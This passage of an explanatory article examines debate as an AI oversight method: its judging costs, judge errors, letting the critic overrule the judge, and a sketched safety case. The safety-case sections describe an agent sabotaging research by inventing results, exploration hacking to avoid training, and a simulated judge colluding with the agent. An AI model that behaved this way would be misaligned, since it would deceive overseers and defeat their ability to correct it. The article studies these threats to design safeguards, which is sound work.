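Doubly-efficient debate needs less judging than random sampling but more work from the models. In the example with 99 papers, it reduces the number of questions for the judge from 293 to one, but the proposer writes out 970,299 claims and the critic checks them all. Random sampling needs only about 87,000 answers from the proposer, so each of its 292 extra questions saves the models from writing or checking about 6,300 claims. If a question costs $6 of an expert's time, doubly-efficient debate is cheaper only if a model can write or check a claim for less than about a tenth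 of a cent.

Both approaches become impractical for deeper arguments. With six such splits, the full argument has about 941 billion claims, too many to write down. Random sampling would skip nearly all of them but would still need about 19,000 questions to catch a false answer with 99% probability.

A developer can reduce how much judging people do by having them judge only during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues envisage using doubly-efficient debate this way. Once the models are in use, they still debate, but nobody judges, and the proposer's output stands unless the critic objects. A developer can also train a model to imitate human judges, which makes it practical to judge thousands of questions, but any mistake the model has learned then affects all of them.

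### A judge that errs at random

Li and colleagues assume that the judge never errs, but their example is easy to extend. Suppose each verdict has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An honest proposer then loses at least one of 293 runs with probability

1 − 0.99²⁹³ ≈ 95%,

so a single loss can no longer decide the matter.

The developer could compare loss rates instead. An honest proposer loses 1% of its runs. A false answer that the protocol can only just detect leads to a false final claim in one run in 64, where it loses 99% of the time. In the other 63, it loses only if the judge errs. Its loss rate is therefore

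(1/64) × 0.99 + (63/64) × 0.01 ≈ 2.5%.

The developer needs about 1,600 runs to tell these rates apart with 99% reliability in both directions, and rejects the answer after 27 or more losses. Deeper arguments need many more runs. With six splits, the difference between the rates falls to 0.024 percentage points, and the number of runs rises from about 19,000 to nearly 4 million. Once the judge's errors outnumber the false claims it sees, the number of runs grows with the square of ρᵈ.

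Rechecking the losses takes much less judging. The developer could put the final claim of every lost run to four more judges and follow the majority of the five. An honest proposer loses about three of the 293 runs at first, so this takes about a dozen extra judgments. The honest proposer's chance of being wrongly rejected falls to about 0.2%, and the protocol still catches the false answer almost 99% of the time.

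Random errors matter less in training because no single verdict decides the outcome. Buhl and colleagues expect them to average out. In the example with three splits, an error rate of 1% reduces the average difference between honest and dishonest rewards by only 2%, and running more debates can make up for that.

Deep prover-estimator debates have less room for error. With twelve splits and ρ = 1.5, an honest proposer facing an honest critic earns about 0.005 per debate. If the final claim is true, the critic gives it a probability of 100%. In the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the proposer still says "too low", as it does for every true claim. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of these claims, the proposer loses 0.01 on average, twice what it earns. The rules let the proposer say "about right" instead, but the proof would need reworking to cover a judge that errs.

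### Errors that repeat

More judges and more runs help only if the errors are independent. Suppose the raters in the literature example always accept papers with a certain statistical mistake. If all 17 of the proposer's false answers concern such papers, the proposer wins every run, and more runs won't change that. The eight votes in Kenton and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation. They even out random variation in the judge's answers, but all eight come from one model and can share its mistakes.

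Training makes this worse because it rewards the proposer for answers that the judge wrongly accepts. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar danger in safety research done by AI agents, where optimisation pressure pushes the agents towards the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Judges may therefore do well on ordinary questions and still fail on those a trained proposer leads them to.

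Human judges also have known biases. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, warns that these can cause systematic errors in oversight. The paper reanalyses earlier work in which simple protocols seemed to help, and finds that the human evaluators probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so such results may overstate how well people would supervise stronger models.

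Saving the judge's time can introduce errors. A judge that sees only the last claim can't notice when a term has changed meaning along the way. Buhl and colleagues point out that prover-estimator debate, unlike cross-examination, has no protection against this.

### Letting the critic overrule the judge

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether doubly-efficient debate could work with a judge that gives wrong answers to a limited set of questions. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to handle such errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

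The critic picks a set of questions, at most a fraction ε of all questions, on which it distrusts the judge. If the debate reaches one of them, the critic may replace the judge's answer with any answer it likes. When the debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win exactly when it has an argument that still holds despite the judge's errors on any such set.

Suppose that all questions are about the 99 papers, each equally likely, and that 66 of the papers are favourable. With ε = 5%, the critic can overturn four of them, which leaves a clear majority of 62. If only 52 were favourable, the critic could reduce the number to 48 and win. The rule therefore favours arguments with a wide margin, as the stability condition does, but here the margin protects against the judge's mistakes.

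It is hard to define the set of questions that ε is a share of. If the set is the questions people normally face, the 99 papers may be such a tiny part of it that the critic can overrule the judge on every one. A reader made this objection with a more extreme case, in which the judge knows whether any given computer program will ever stop and the debate is about one program. The critic could rewrite every answer that bears on that program, because one program is a minute fraction of all programs.

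The alternative is to count the questions that reach the judge in debates between trained models. A developer can observe these questions, but they may be strange, so evidence about human accuracy on ordinary questions may not apply to them.

The critic's set is also far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of the critic once it has seen the main question, then asking the copy whether it distrusts the judge on a particular question, restarting from the same saved state each time. The developer checks a random sample of questions to make sure the copy doesn't object too often. As in cross-examination, the copy can't adapt its answers to the debate, but it has to work out in advance where the judge might fail, which could be very hard.

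It is also unclear how to choose ε when there are no correct answers to compare with people's. A commenter on the post suggested giving a sample of questions to larger, more expert teams with more time. The commenter also suggested raising ε until the models stop making useful progress, then lowering it a little. This second method gives about the most protection that still allows useful progress, but people's real error rate could be higher than the chosen ε.

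### What a safety case would have to show

Buhl and colleagues sketch the safety case a developer would need before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In their scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research, and the agent might sabotage the work, for instance by inventing results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, on a task that would take a person a week or two. It then sends out a paper, and the company resets the data centre.

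The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers at most a small share of the time.
3. Its error rate stays low while the company uses it.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to unacceptable harm.

The second claim depends on the judge, which in this scenario is a model that simulates people. The developer therefore has to limit systematic errors both in people's judgments and in the model's simulation of them. Trial debates on questions with known answers could provide evidence about people's errors, but judges who do well in mathematics may do worse on questions whose answers nobody can check. The simulation might also misrepresent people deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Buhl and colleagues do not know how low these errors would have to be, and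 they expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest letting debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge, which is similar to Irving's idea.

The main threat to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying behaviour that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues have no reliable way to rule this out. As one check, they propose keeping the proposer fixed and training the critic further. If the proposer's reward does not fall much, they would count that as evidence that the proposer was not exploration hacking. But thorough exploration is useful only if the judge's verdicts are sound. With a biased judge, it would also uncover more ways to exploit the bias.

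To support the third claim, the company keeps debating the agent's answers and actions after deployment and retrains the agent at short intervals. Judging therefore continues for as long as the agent is in use, which is another reason to simulate the judge. The company applies a stricter check to the finished paper, using it only if it passes every one of several debates. If a judge wrongly fails a sound paper 1% of the time, independently in each debate, requiring ten passes would reject about 10% of sound papers.

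The fourth claim holds only if sabotage takes many bad actions. A low average error rate does not guarantee that the errors are spread out. An agent that makes no errors in 99 runs and only errors in the hundredth still averages 1%, so retraining would have to catch the bad run early. The error rate also covers only wrong answers, and Holland and colleagues show that a debater who plays honestly within the rules may still be pursuing other aims.

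Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind. Even a complete argument would not cover settings where one or two errors could be catastrophic, because retraining would come too late.
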